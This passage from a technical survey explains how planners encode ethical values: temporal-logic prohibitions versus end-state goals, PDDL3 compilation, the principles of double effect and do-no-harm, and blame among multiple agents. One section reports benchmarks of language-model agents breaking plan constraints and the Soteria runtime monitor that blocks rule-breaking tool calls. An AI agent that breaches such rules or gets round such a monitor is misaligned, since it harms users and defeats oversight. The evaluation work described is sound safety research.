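The blood-delivery robot already has fluents of this kind, because no action in Grandi and colleagues' model makes *dangerous* or *annoyed* false. Once either becomes true, it stays true until the end of the history. G¬*dangerous* and FG¬*dangerous* therefore agree on every history the model allows, as do G¬*annoyed* and FG¬*annoyed*. Writing both values with FG would not change any of the robot's choices.

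That agreement depends on the list of actions. If the designer added an apology that made *annoyed* false, the robot could satisfy FG¬*annoyed* by sounding its horn and then apologising, but would still violate G¬*annoyed*. The model would then need two fluents, one for whether anyone is annoyed now and one for whether the robot has ever annoyed anyone.

*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) uses the construction for preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty. Each preference P has a fluent "P-violated". After the ordinary actions comes a special action called *end*, and the planner must then either "collect" or "forgo" each preference. Collecting P has zero cost and requires P-violated to be false. Forgoing P has a cost equal to P's penalty and requires P-violated to be true. An ordinary planner that minimises total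 cost will then find the plan with the best trade-off between action costs and penalties.

If Adam has both toys and Rob moves one to Beth, for example, the planner collects both subsistence formulas and equality, and forgoes property.

Because stopping is itself an action, *end*, a designer could also rewrite the equality value as a prohibition on stopping with unequal shares.

### From formulas to automata

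The same method works for every LTLf formula, although it may need more than one extra fluent. The general method uses a finite automaton, which reads a history one state at a time and is always in one of finitely many modes. (Modes are usually called "states", but that could be confused with states of the world.) A transition table determines the next mode from the current mode and the state being read. Some modes are accepting, and the automaton accepts a history if it is in an accepting mode after reading the last state.

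Here are automata for the two basic kinds of value. Each starts in its first listed mode and reads the state at point 0 first.

| Formula | Mode | Next mode if p is true | Next mode if p is false | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G¬p | unbroken | broken | unbroken | yes |
| G¬p | broken | broken | broken | no |
| FGp | off | on | off | no |
| FGp | on | on | off | yes |

The automaton can never leave the mode "broken", but the automaton for FGp can move from "off" to "on" whenever p becomes true. More generally, a formula is a safety property on finite histories exactly when its automaton, once it has started reading, can never move from a non-accepting mode to an accepting one.

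A planner can combine each state of the world with a mode and have each action update both. A history satisfies the formula exactly when its last combined state has an accepting mode, so the formula becomes a condition on the last combined state. The same construction works for actions with uncertain results, where the planner uses probabilities.

For FGp the mode is redundant, since it is "on" exactly when p is true in the current state. For G¬p the mode adds information, because p may have been true earlier even if it is false now. The automaton for G(*harm* → F *compensate*) also adds information, because it records whether a harm is still awaiting compensation.

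These automata are tiny, but some formulas need very large ones. The number of modes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, according to *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022). If the bound were 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, it would exceed four billion at n = 5.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next modes, and it accepts a history if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. It needs only exponentially many modes. For example, to check that a door was closed exactly ten steps before the plan ended, a nondeterministic automaton can guess which state is ten steps from the end and then count down, which takes 12 modes. A deterministic automaton has to track whether the door was closed in each of the latest 11 states, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 modes. When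 actions have only one possible result, the nondeterministic version is enough for planning, because the planner can choose the guesses along with the actions.

### What a state records

Whether a value counts as an end-state condition therefore depends on what a state records. Two designers could model the same events differently, one using states that list only who has which toy and the other using states that also list which toys someone has stolen. In the second model, but not the first, "no toy is stolen" is a condition on the last state. If states recorded everything that had happened so far, every LTLf value would be an end-state value.

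The distinction still matters once the fluents are fixed. The first designer cannot write a ban on theft as an end-state condition, and the second can do so only by using a fluent that no action makes false. The action model then supplies the permanence that G¬p would express in the formula. Philosophers do something similar when they redescribe the duty not to steal as the aim of reaching an outcome in which nobody has stolen.

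### Dropping partial plans

The two kinds of value also differ in how much work they save the planner. Suppose there are four toys and only Rob acts. He has 25 actions at each step, including *skip*, so there are 25⁵ = 9,765,625 five-step plans. Property forbids 16 of those actions because they move toys that belong to someone else. A planner that drops a partial plan as soon as it contains a forbidden move has only 9⁵ = 59,049 plans left to consider.

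The planner has no such test for equality, since later gifts may even out the shares. It could sometimes work out that equality is already impossible, for instance if Rob has given three of his four toys to Adam and may not take any back. But that requires reasoning about what can still happen, whereas the planner can detect a breach of property from the action itself.

Dropping a plan at the first breach is safe only if the prohibition is a hard constraint. If respect for property is one of several ranked values, the best plan may violate it. But once the planner has found a complete plan that satisfies every value at the top rank, it can still drop any partial plan that has broken a prohibition at that rank, because no later action can make the partial plan as good as the complete one.

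### Compiling constraints away

Translating a problem with temporal constraints into an equivalent problem without them is called compilation, and the result can go to any standard planner. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, built a compiler called TCORE for the PDDL3 operators that involve no numbers. It avoids automata and treats constraints in two ways, depending on whether later actions can repair a violation:

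- "Always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before" are beyond repair once violated. TCORE adds preconditions that block any action which would violate them.
- "Sometime" and "sometime-after" can be satisfied later. TCORE adds a fluent for whether each one is satisfied so far and requires that fluent in the goal.

TCORE finds the right precondition by regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a given formula to be true after it. In the blood-delivery world, *dangerous* is true after the horn sounds if and only if the robot is near the theatre or *dangerous* was already true. To enforce "always ¬*dangerous*", TCORE would therefore add a precondition to sounding the horn: the robot is not near the theatre and *dangerous* is false. Asking someone to move doesn't affect *dangerous*, so that action stays as it was. An "always" constraint needs no extra fluent, because the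 planner can never breach it.

Bonassi and colleagues compared TCORE with five other systems on 416 problems in five domains, allowing 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each. The table shows how many problems the three best systems solved. These are TCORE, OPTIC (a planner that handles PDDL3 constraints directly), and an automaton-based compiler by Baier and McIlraith.

| Domain | Problems | TCORE | Automaton-based compiler | OPTIC |
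|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 94 | 92 | 35 | 33 |
| TPP | 98 | 22 | 58 | 9 |
| Trucks | 79 | 78 | 41 | 67 |
| Openstack | 90 | 88 | 78 | 89 |
| Storage | 55 | 31 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 416 | 311 | 235 | 228 |

TCORE did poorly in TPP because, before compiling, it has to list every action separately for every combination of objects, and on several TPP problems it never finished the list. OPTIC did best in Openstack, where a planner can enforce all the constraints by dropping partial plans. Worst-case output size was a poor guide to performance. A compiler whose output grows only polynomially solved 19 problems, far fewer than the one whose output can grow exponentially.

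The benchmark problems were all solvable by design, because Bonassi and colleagues took plans that other planners had found and turned the preferences those plans satisfied into hard constraints. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how quickly a planner can detect that no plan satisfies all the required values.

De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti avoid large automata by switching to pure-past temporal logic, whose operators describe the history up to the current point. They include Y ("at the previous point"), O ("at some point so far") and H ("at every point so far"). A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the history's last point. In this logic "at end φ" is φ, "always ¬p" is H¬p, and the fluent *violated* is Op.

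The truth value of a backward-looking formula is easy to update as the plan grows. H¬p is true now if p is false now and H¬p was true at the previous point. The planner therefore needs only the current state and the previous truth values of a few subformulas. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the translation into a standard planning problem is only polynomially larger than the original. Plan4Past, a compiler released in 2023, implements the method.

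Pure-past logic can express exactly the same properties as LTLf, but the best known translations between them can make a formula triply exponentially longer. The designer therefore has to write the value in pure-past form from the start. This is easy for a rule about what must already have happened, such as H(*operate* → YO *consent*), which means that every operation follows an earlier consent.

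### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Grandi and colleagues measured the difficulty of several tasks that face a single planner with ranked values, using the comparison by inclusion.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether one given plan is at least as good as another | polynomial time |
| Decide whether the values are in conflict, so that no plan satisfies them all | PSPACE-complete |
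| Decide whether a set of retained values gives up no more than it must | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether any plan of at most k steps is better than a given plan | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Its complete problems are the hardest in the class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

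A planner can easily compare two plans by generating both histories and checking each value on them. Searching for a plan is hard because n fluents allow 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Classical planning with a single goal is already PSPACE-complete, so adding ranked temporal values doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class. Still, Grandi and colleagues accept that in practice a planner often can't guarantee a non-dominated plan, and call for approximate methods.

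The proof that the value-conflict problem is in PSPACE skips a step. It joins all the values into one formula and uses that formula as the goal for a classical planner. A classical goal can only describe the last state, but the values may contain the temporal operators G, F or U, so the proof also needs a step that converts the formula into an automaton.

The result itself is correct, since planning for LTLf goals with deterministic actions is also PSPACE-complete, as De Giacomo and colleagues explain. The automaton may be exponentially large, but the planner never has to write it out. It can build a plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and mode and computing the next mode when needed.

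The proof for the last task in the table has a similar gap, because it stores the whole rival plan in memory. The input gives the limit k as a number, so a ten-digit limit of one billion allows a plan with a billion actions to store. Building the rival plan one action at a time solves this problem too.

### Plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan as text without searching through states. This process doesn't ensure that the plan respects a constraint, so a separate program has to check it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines a safe plan as one whose history satisfies a temporal formula under the finite-trace rules of LTLf. Its measure of performance, the safe success rate, is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly with a safe plan.

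More constraints make planning harder for language models. In *LexiCon*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) described planning problems in English, each with one to ten PDDL3 constraints, and checked the answers with a version of TCORE. In a block-stacking domain, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. The failures include many plans that went wrong for reasons other than breaking a constraint, such as picking up a box from the wrong place. Newer models may do better.

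In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported breaches separately. They took four standard planning domains and added hard PDDL3 constraints, such as never putting a block on a fragile one. They then trained small open models in two stages, first on correct plans and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the models' plans. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on 50 new problems per domain, so 2% is one problem.

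| Domain | Success: untrained / first stage / both stages | Constraint violations: untrained / first stage / both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2% / 70% / 88% | 0% / 2% / 0% |
| Ferry | 0% / 86% / 96% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Grippers | 2% / 92% / 98% | 46% / 4% / 2% |
| Spanner | 0% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The zeros for the untrained model are misleading because most of its plans were unreadable or attempted an impossible action, so the checker stopped before it could find a breach. This also explains why violations in Ferry rose after the first stage, when most plans ran to the end. The trained model's violations averaged 4% when it received the problems in English, compared with 0.5% in PDDL3.

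The scoring program always gave a plan that breached a constraint a lower score than one that only missed the goal. Among plans with a breach, the score rose with the number of steps before the first breach. Among plans that only missed the goal, it rose with the share of the goal that was true at the end. Fan and colleagues could grade plans this way because a breach happens at a particular step, while a goal can be partly achieved.

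*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that carry out office tasks by calling software tools. One rule is that an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. The model first writes a plan with branches. Before the model acts, a verification program adds a "ghost state" that logs every call and its result, and checks the rules wherever the plan can end. The ghost state serves the same purpose as the fluent *violated*, but holds a full log instead of a single true-or-false value. While the plan is running, a monitor also blocks any call that would break a rule.

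The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Without Soteria, the model received the rules only as text.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed, without Soteria | Completed with no violation, without Soteria | Total violations, without Soteria | Completed with no violation, with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | 90.4% |
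| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | 18.6% |

With Soteria, there were no violations on any benchmark, for this model or the three others tested. This is limited evidence for the system, because the monitor enforces the same written rules used to count violations. A wrongly written rule would go undetected, and He and colleagues did correct some of their rules while auditing the results. Verifying plans in advance by itself reduced violations on the airline tasks only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash, and only the monitor brought them to zero. The higher completion rates are better evidence, since blocking calls does not by itself complete tasks.

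One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing to it. Blocking individual calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by finishing without reading the file back, not by making any single call. He et al. therefore verify beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step, and check again for unmet obligations when the task ends.

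## Can a planner separate duties from outcomes without temporal logic?

A designer can also separate duties from outcomes by giving each action and each fact a number for its moral value. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) do this in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, then judge a finished plan by a named ethical principle. A longer journal version followed in 2020.

An action or fact is morally bad if its number is negative, good if it is positive and neutral if it is zero. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it:

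u(s) = Σ(f true in s) u(f)

An action's value can differ from the values of its effects. A designer can make lying bad in itself even if all the effects of a particular lie are good. The model also allows events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as a train passing.

### Six principles

Let π be a plan and sₙ its final state. Lindner and colleagues define six principles:

- Deontology permits π if u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in π.
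- Utilitarianism permits π if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.
- Do-no-harm permits π if every bad fact in sₙ would still hold at the end whichever of the plan's actions the agent skipped.
- The Asimovian principle permits π if, for every bad fact in sₙ, no alternative plan ends without that fact. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction.
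- Do-no-instrumental-harm permits π if no bad fact in sₙ is a means to part of the goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave that part of the goal unachieved.
- Double effect permits π if deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm both permit it, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, and u(sₙ) > 0.

The do-no-harm test replays the plan with some actions removed. If a later action then becomes impossible, the replay skips it too. The test has to try every subset of actions because harm can have several causes. For example, if Rob upsets Adam twice, removing either action alone still leaves Adam upset.

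### A borrowed ladder

Suppose Beth is stuck in a tree and Adam has a ladder. Rob can take the ladder without asking, rescue Beth with it and return it. The goal is for Beth to be on the ground. Taking the ladder and Rob having it each have a value of −1. Beth being on the ground has a value of 5, and her being in the tree has a value of −5. Everything else is neutral.

| | Take, rescue, return | Take, rescue | Do nothing |
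|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the final state | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Deontology | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Asimovian principle | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Double effect | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Doing nothing passes the do-no-harm test because Rob did not put Beth in the tree, but it fails the double-effect test because the final state has a negative value.

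If Rob returns the ladder, only the −1 assigned to taking it counts against his plan. The other tests depend on bad facts in the final state, and by then Adam has his ladder back. If the designer made *take* neutral, all six principles would permit the plan, even though Rob could rescue Beth only by temporarily depriving Adam of his ladder.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their do-no-harm principle allows an agent to cause harm and heal it later. They suggest adding facts that become true when harm happens and stay true, as the fluent *violated* does. Suppose *take* also makes a permanent fact *deprived* true, with a value of −1. Do-no-harm then forbids the plan, because skipping *take* would have kept *deprived* false. Do-no-instrumental-harm still permits it, because the rescue would succeed even if *deprived* were deleted from the effects of *take*, so *deprived* does not count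 as a means.

### When is harm a means?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both cases, acting results in one death instead of five. Utilitarianism therefore permits both actions, and do-no-harm forbids both. Double effect permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man, and many people also judge the two cases differently.

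Pushing the man fails the double-effect test for two reasons. Lindner and colleagues give the act of pushing a value of −1, and the man's death is a means to saving the five. The second reason depends on their use of a single fact, *deadOnTrack*, to represent both his death and his position on the track. Without that effect, he stays on the bridge and the five die.

If a designer split this into two facts, *dead* and *onTrack*, and made only *dead* bad, deleting *dead* would leave the man on the track, where he would still stop the trolley. His death would then be a side effect, and only the −1 on pushing would forbid the plan. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

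Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, gave a smart home a double-effect test for its actions and expected it to evacuate people from a fire at night. People's safety was worth 10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it uses resources. People needed light to leave, so the lights were a bad means to a good end, and the test ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher are moving towards treating resource use as a separate consequence of having the lights on rather than as a means. They conclude that designers should test such systems on specific scenarios even after the people affected have approved the values.

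Means are harder to identify in plans with several actions. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, either is enough to make an object visible, so the test has to delete the light from both actions. But deleting an effect everywhere can give the wrong answer. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while removing only one changes it. The definition therefore covers deletions from every subset of the actions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) had already sketched a double-effect test for STRIPS-style planning, but Lindner and colleagues object that it does not recognise combinations of actions as causes.

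### How hard are the tests?

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a given plan |
|---|---|
| Deontology | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism, Asimovian principle | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological test only has to read through the plan once, looking for bad actions.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For do-no-harm, the proof is a set of actions whose omission would have prevented some harm. Checking one set is easy, but a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ such sets. Double effect is equally hard because it includes the test for means. Its other conditions can be checked in polynomial time.

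Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle require comparing a plan with everything the agent could have done instead. Even the shortest route to a better state may be exponentially long, so there may be no short proof that a plan is impermissible.

These results do not show that outcomes are always harder to check than duties. The utilitarian test is hard because a plan passes only if it is the best available. Similarly, with ranked LTLf values, checking a given plan is easy but looking for a better one is hard, whether the values are end-state conditions or prohibitions. The deontological test is easy partly because the designer has already decided which actions are bad. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) also cautions that the results do not prove deontology more efficient as a normative theory.

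### Searching for harmless plans

For *Moral Planning* (2018), a master's project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger built a planner that searches for do-no-harm plans. He tested it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto goal squares. In his version, moving onto a cat's square or pushing a crate onto it kills the cat, and leaving a crate on a railway track at the wrong time causes a crash.

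The planner uses A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising partial plans first. Benninger compared ordinary A*, which ignores harm, with several ways of finding a permissible plan. The table includes three of them:

- "Avoidable harm" runs the do-no-harm test on every partial plan and postpones those that fail.
- "Any harm" postpones partial plans with bad facts, whether or not the player caused them.
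- "Final check" searches as usual and tests only plans that reach the goal.

The first two methods also test each plan that reaches the goal. The times are in seconds, for searches that used no heuristic to estimate the distance to the goal.

| Problem | Plan cost: ordinary / do-no-harm | Ordinary A* | Avoidable harm | Any harm | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
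| 2 | 7 / 9 | 0.001 | 3.523 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 5 / 22 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.168 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 5 / 22 | 0.001 | over 3,600 | 744 | 851 |

We can't infer much about speed in general from four small puzzles, but the last two show where the difficulty lies. Problem 4 is Problem 3 with an added train crash that nobody can prevent. The solution to Problem 3 ends with no harm, so it passes immediately. In Problem 4, the final state includes the crash, so the planner has to confirm that skipping actions could not have prevented it. A plan with 22 actions has 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets of actions to check.

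Benninger also found that the verdict can depend on how the designer writes the actions. Suppose a plan contains "move from square 1 to square 2" and then "move from square 2 to square 3". If the replay skips the first move, the second becomes impossible, so the replay skips that as well. It may then miss a way of avoiding harm, and the planner may approve a harmful plan. Writing both actions as "move right" fixed this in one example, but translating the problem for the planner then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. Benninger therefore ran the benchmark on the original version.

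He suggests forbidding temporary harm as well, partly because allowing it is unintuitive. The planner could then discard a partial plan as soon as the plan caused avoidable harm, much as it can when a plan violates an invariant prohibition.

### Explaining a verdict

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses the same numbers with a simpler test for causing harm. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds in the final state and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This test avoids checking subsets, but gives a different answer when the harm would have existed anyway. If Adam is already upset and Rob does something that would also upset him, Rob causes the harm under the simpler test but not under the original.

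The simpler test is also easy to build into a planning problem. For each bad fact, Krarup and colleagues add a fluent that records whether an action has produced it. Unlike *violated*, this fluent becomes false if a later action removes the harm, so temporary harm is allowed. The goal then requires that no harm produced by the plan remain at the end. To enforce deontology, they remove all the bad actions from the problem.

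A user can ask why the robot chose one action over another. The system then plans again with the user's alternative and explains its verdict on each plan. Under the do-no-harm principle, for example, it explains that pulling the trolley lever would cause one person's death, whereas refraining would not cause the deaths of the five.

Krarup and colleagues tested such explanations in an online study and analysed responses from 245 participants. Each participant read a robot's judgment about the lever, explained by one of three principles, and then predicted its judgment about the footbridge. Those who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot significantly more likely to approve of pushing the man than those who read the deontological or do-no-harm explanation. Adding a description of the alternative to the explanation made no significant difference. Since both dilemmas involve a single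 choice, the study does not show whether people would understand explanations of longer plans.

### Ranked principles and repeated breaches

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues rank principles instead of adding up values. Their rules specify which principle an action breaches in a given context. A planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it affects. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the agent reasons about ethics this way only in exceptional circumstances, because the designers assume that testing or verification has already made its normal behaviour ethical.

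The agent prefers plans that breach fewer and less important principles, and repeated breaches count separately. In one example, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its principles, from most to least important, are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property.

| Landing site | Principle breached |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
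| Field with power lines | do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | do not harm people |

The aircraft lands in the empty field if it can, and among people only if no other site is available. Dennis and colleagues checked its choice for every combination of available sites using model checking, a method that examines all possible runs of a program. This establishes that the agent follows its ranking, given what it believes about each plan, but it can still choose badly if a plan is labeled incorrectly.

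Ranking the breaches lets the agent choose the least bad plan when every plan breaches something. Most of the principles that Lindner and colleagues define only permit or forbid a plan. The Asimovian principle forbids every option in both trolley problems, so it gives no guidance. However, Lindner and colleagues point out that the 2016 system does not distinguish harm used as a means from other harm.

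### What the numbers add and leave out

The deontological test is an invariant prohibition in another notation. For a single agent i, it is equivalent to

G ⋀(u(a) < 0) ¬do(i, a)

It therefore has the same all-or-nothing problem, and an action worth −1,000 is no more forbidden than one worth −1.

A planner that adds up the value of the final state can weigh five deaths against one, which a single true-or-false formula cannot do. But adding values also lets many small benefits outweigh a serious harm, as PDDL3's penalties do. The tests for causation and means compare what happened with what would have happened if part of the plan had been missing, a comparison that a single LTLf formula cannot make.

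Temporal formulas are better at expressing order and deadlines. One such rule is that nobody may operate on a patient without earlier consent. An action has a fixed value, so the action *operate* cannot be bad before consent and neutral afterwards. The designer can split it into two actions, one that requires a fluent that records consent to be true and one that requires it to be false, and make only the second bad.

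Splitting actions does not help with a duty to do something by a deadline. If Beth has promised to return Adam's book by supper but keeps the book, her plan may contain no bad action. The designer could add a supper event that makes *overdue* true if she still has the book, and give *overdue* a negative value. The deontological test would still permit her plan, because *overdue* is a fact and the test covers only actions.

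## What changes when other agents act or outcomes are uncertain?

So far, a plan and an initial state have determined a single history. But if Rob chooses only his own actions and does not know what Adam and Beth will do, or if his actions have uncertain results, one plan can lead to many histories, and a value may hold in some and fail in others.

### Best cases and worst cases

Grandi and colleagues define two ways for an agent to compare its own plans when it knows nothing about the other agents' plans. In optimistic comparison, the agent judges each plan by the best history it could lead to, and in pessimistic comparison, by the worst. In both, plans have a fixed maximum length, and the agent compares histories by the number of values satisfied at each rank.

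Suppose Rob has two toys, the children have none, and plans last two steps. The values are ranked in the usual order of subsistence, then property, then equality.

| Rob's plan | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Give one toy to each child | every value satisfied | subsistence (both children) and property violated |
| Skip twice | only property violated | the same |
| Give toy 1 to Adam, then move it to Beth | only property violated | the same |

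The worst case is the same whatever Rob does, because the children can spoil any of his plans. When Rob tries to give a toy away, Adam can try to take the same toy at the same moment, which violates property and leaves the toy with Rob. If Rob skips, Adam can violate property by trying to move a toy that Beth does not have. Both children end up with nothing, which satisfies equality but none of the values ranked above it. Pessimistic comparison therefore treats all of Rob's plans as equally good, including those in which he steals.

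Optimistic comparison does rank the fair plan above stealing. Once Rob has taken a toy from Adam, nothing the children do can make property true, so stealing has a worse best case. Grandi and colleagues say that if Rob's plan respects property, its best case will too, but skipping twice is an exception. Rob then keeps both toys, and the children can get them only by taking them. Because subsistence outranks property, the best case is the one in which each child takes a toy from Rob, which violates property. An optimistic Rob therefore ranks skipping twice equal to stealing.

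Optimism gives no guidance in another of their examples, in which several agents share the value that somebody should empty the bin. Whatever one agent does, the bin gets emptied in the best case, because someone else can do it. An optimistic agent therefore has no reason to empty it, and if all the agents are optimistic, the bin may stay full. A pessimistic agent would empty it, since the worst case of doing nothing is a full bin.

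Grandi and colleagues call a planning problem resilient if every individual plan can be part of a best possible joint plan. They prove that optimistic comparison ranks no individual plan above another in a resilient problem, such as the bin example. They call a problem fragile if every individual plan can be part of a worst possible joint plan, and prove that pessimistic comparison then ranks no individual plan above another. The toy world is fragile when Rob starts with all the toys.

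### A prohibition on Rob alone

The toy world is fragile partly because of how the designer wrote property. The formula forbids theft by anyone, so Adam can violate it whatever Rob does. Suppose that the designer replaces it with a prohibition on Rob alone:

G ⋀(j ≠ Rob, j ≠ l, A ∈ toys) ¬do(Rob, Move(j, l, A))

Only Rob can violate this formula. In the worst case, the children still end up with nothing, so all of his plans tie on subsistence. But an honest plan now satisfies property even in its worst case, while a plan with a theft violates it in its worst case, so pessimistic comparison ranks honest plans higher. The comparison still gives Rob no reason to hand out the toys, because the children could block every gift.

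Grandi and colleagues assume that all the agents share one value base, so a rule about Rob alone would look odd. Splitting property into three equally ranked formulas, one for each agent, has the same effect as such a rule. The worst case then satisfies one of the three formulas if Rob is honest and none if he steals.

This works only for prohibitions on actions, since other agents may be able to bring about a forbidden state such as *annoyed*.

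### Anticipated blame

Another approach is to keep the shared values and consider which violations would be Rob's fault. Grandi and colleagues define two kinds of blameworthiness for a plan π and a value ω:

- Rob is passively blameworthy if there is some combination of plans for the others under which π violates ω, but another plan of Rob's would have satisfied it.
- Rob is actively blameworthy if π violates ω whatever the others do, although some joint plan would have satisfied it.

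Both are anticipated, since Rob works them out before acting. At that stage passive blame is only a possibility, because it depends on what the others do next.

| Plan | Value | Passive blame | Active blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never empty the bin | someone empties the bin | yes | no |
| Empty the bin | someone empties the bin | no | no |
| Rob takes a child's toy | property | yes | yes |
| Rob takes nothing | property | no | no |

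An agent that leaves the bin alone is not actively blameworthy, because someone else could still empty it. It is passively blameworthy, because if nobody else acted, it could have prevented the failure. Rob avoids both kinds of blame for property by taking nothing. If Adam steals anyway, Rob could not have prevented it with a different plan, because Adam's plan is a fixed list of actions. Judging plans by blame therefore gives the right answer both where optimism fails and where pessimism fails.

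Grandi and colleagues apply this test only to property in the toy world, and subsistence is harder. Suppose Rob gives toy 1 to Adam and then toy 2 to Beth, but Adam tries to grab toy 1 at the first step. The two moves clash, and Adam ends up with nothing. If Rob had skipped the first step, Adam would have got the toy. Rob is therefore passively blameworthy for Adam's subsistence even under the fair plan, although he could not have foreseen the clash.

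These tests are also hard to compute, because the planner has to consider everything the other agents might do. Comparing two joint plans takes polynomial time, but comparing two individual plans optimistically or pessimistically is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether an agent is actively or passively blameworthy. Grandi and colleagues do not define a way to rank plans by blame, but they point out that any reasonable ranking would be PSPACE-hard.

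### Strategies and excuses

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) adds contributive responsibility, which falls on each member of a group that brings about an outcome together. If every agent leaves the bin alone, they jointly guarantee that it stays full, even though no single agent does. The paper also outlines a translation into PDDL, so that existing planners can compute who would be responsible.

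De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, replace fixed plans with strategies, which choose each action based on what has happened so far. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that the other succeeds against. They call an agent inexcusably responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented that outcome with a strategy that dominates the one it used.

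Their example is a robot that decides each morning and afternoon whether to water a plant, without knowing whether it will rain. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, the plant dies and the robot is passively responsible. If extra water does no harm, always watering dominates never watering, so the robot has no excuse. If too much water would also kill the plant, a robot that waters it after a dry morning, just before a downpour, is still passively responsible for its death. But this robot has an excuse, because the plant would also have died if the robot had left it dry and the rain had not come.

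An agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility by following a best-effort strategy, one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Such a strategy always exists, but finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Assigning blame afterwards is also difficult, because the history shows what the environment did but not how it would have responded to a different strategy. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore use a weak condition for blame, holding the agent responsible on a given history if at least one environment strategy consistent with that history would make it responsible.

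The definition of an excuse also deals with one outcome at a time. If we apply it to Rob's fixed two-step plans, giving both toys to Adam dominates the fair plan for Adam's subsistence, because it does at least as well for him whatever the children do, and better if he grabs at toy 1. The fair plan would then be inexcusable with respect to Adam, even though the alternative gives Beth nothing. Rob still needs a ranking to decide whose subsistence he may put at risk.

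### Markov decision processes

Worst-case and blame-based evaluations both leave out probability. A pessimistic planner gives a disaster the same weight whether its chance is one in two or one in a million.

The standard model for planning with probabilities is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states and actions, as in classical planning, but an action can have several possible results. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. Since the agent cannot know in advance which state it will reach, it needs a policy, which specifies an action for every state. The best policy maximises expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. The value of a state under that policy satisfies

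V(s) = max(a) Σ(s′) T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

Under a policy, every history has a probability, so every LTLf formula has a probability of being true. If the formula depends on earlier states, the planner tracks an automaton's state along with the state of the world. As plans get longer, the probability of meeting an end-state condition changes very differently from the probability of obeying a prohibition.

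Suppose that at each step a robot has an independent 1% chance of annoying someone, who gets over it by the next step.

| Steps | Nobody annoyed at the end | Nobody ever annoyed | Expected number of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
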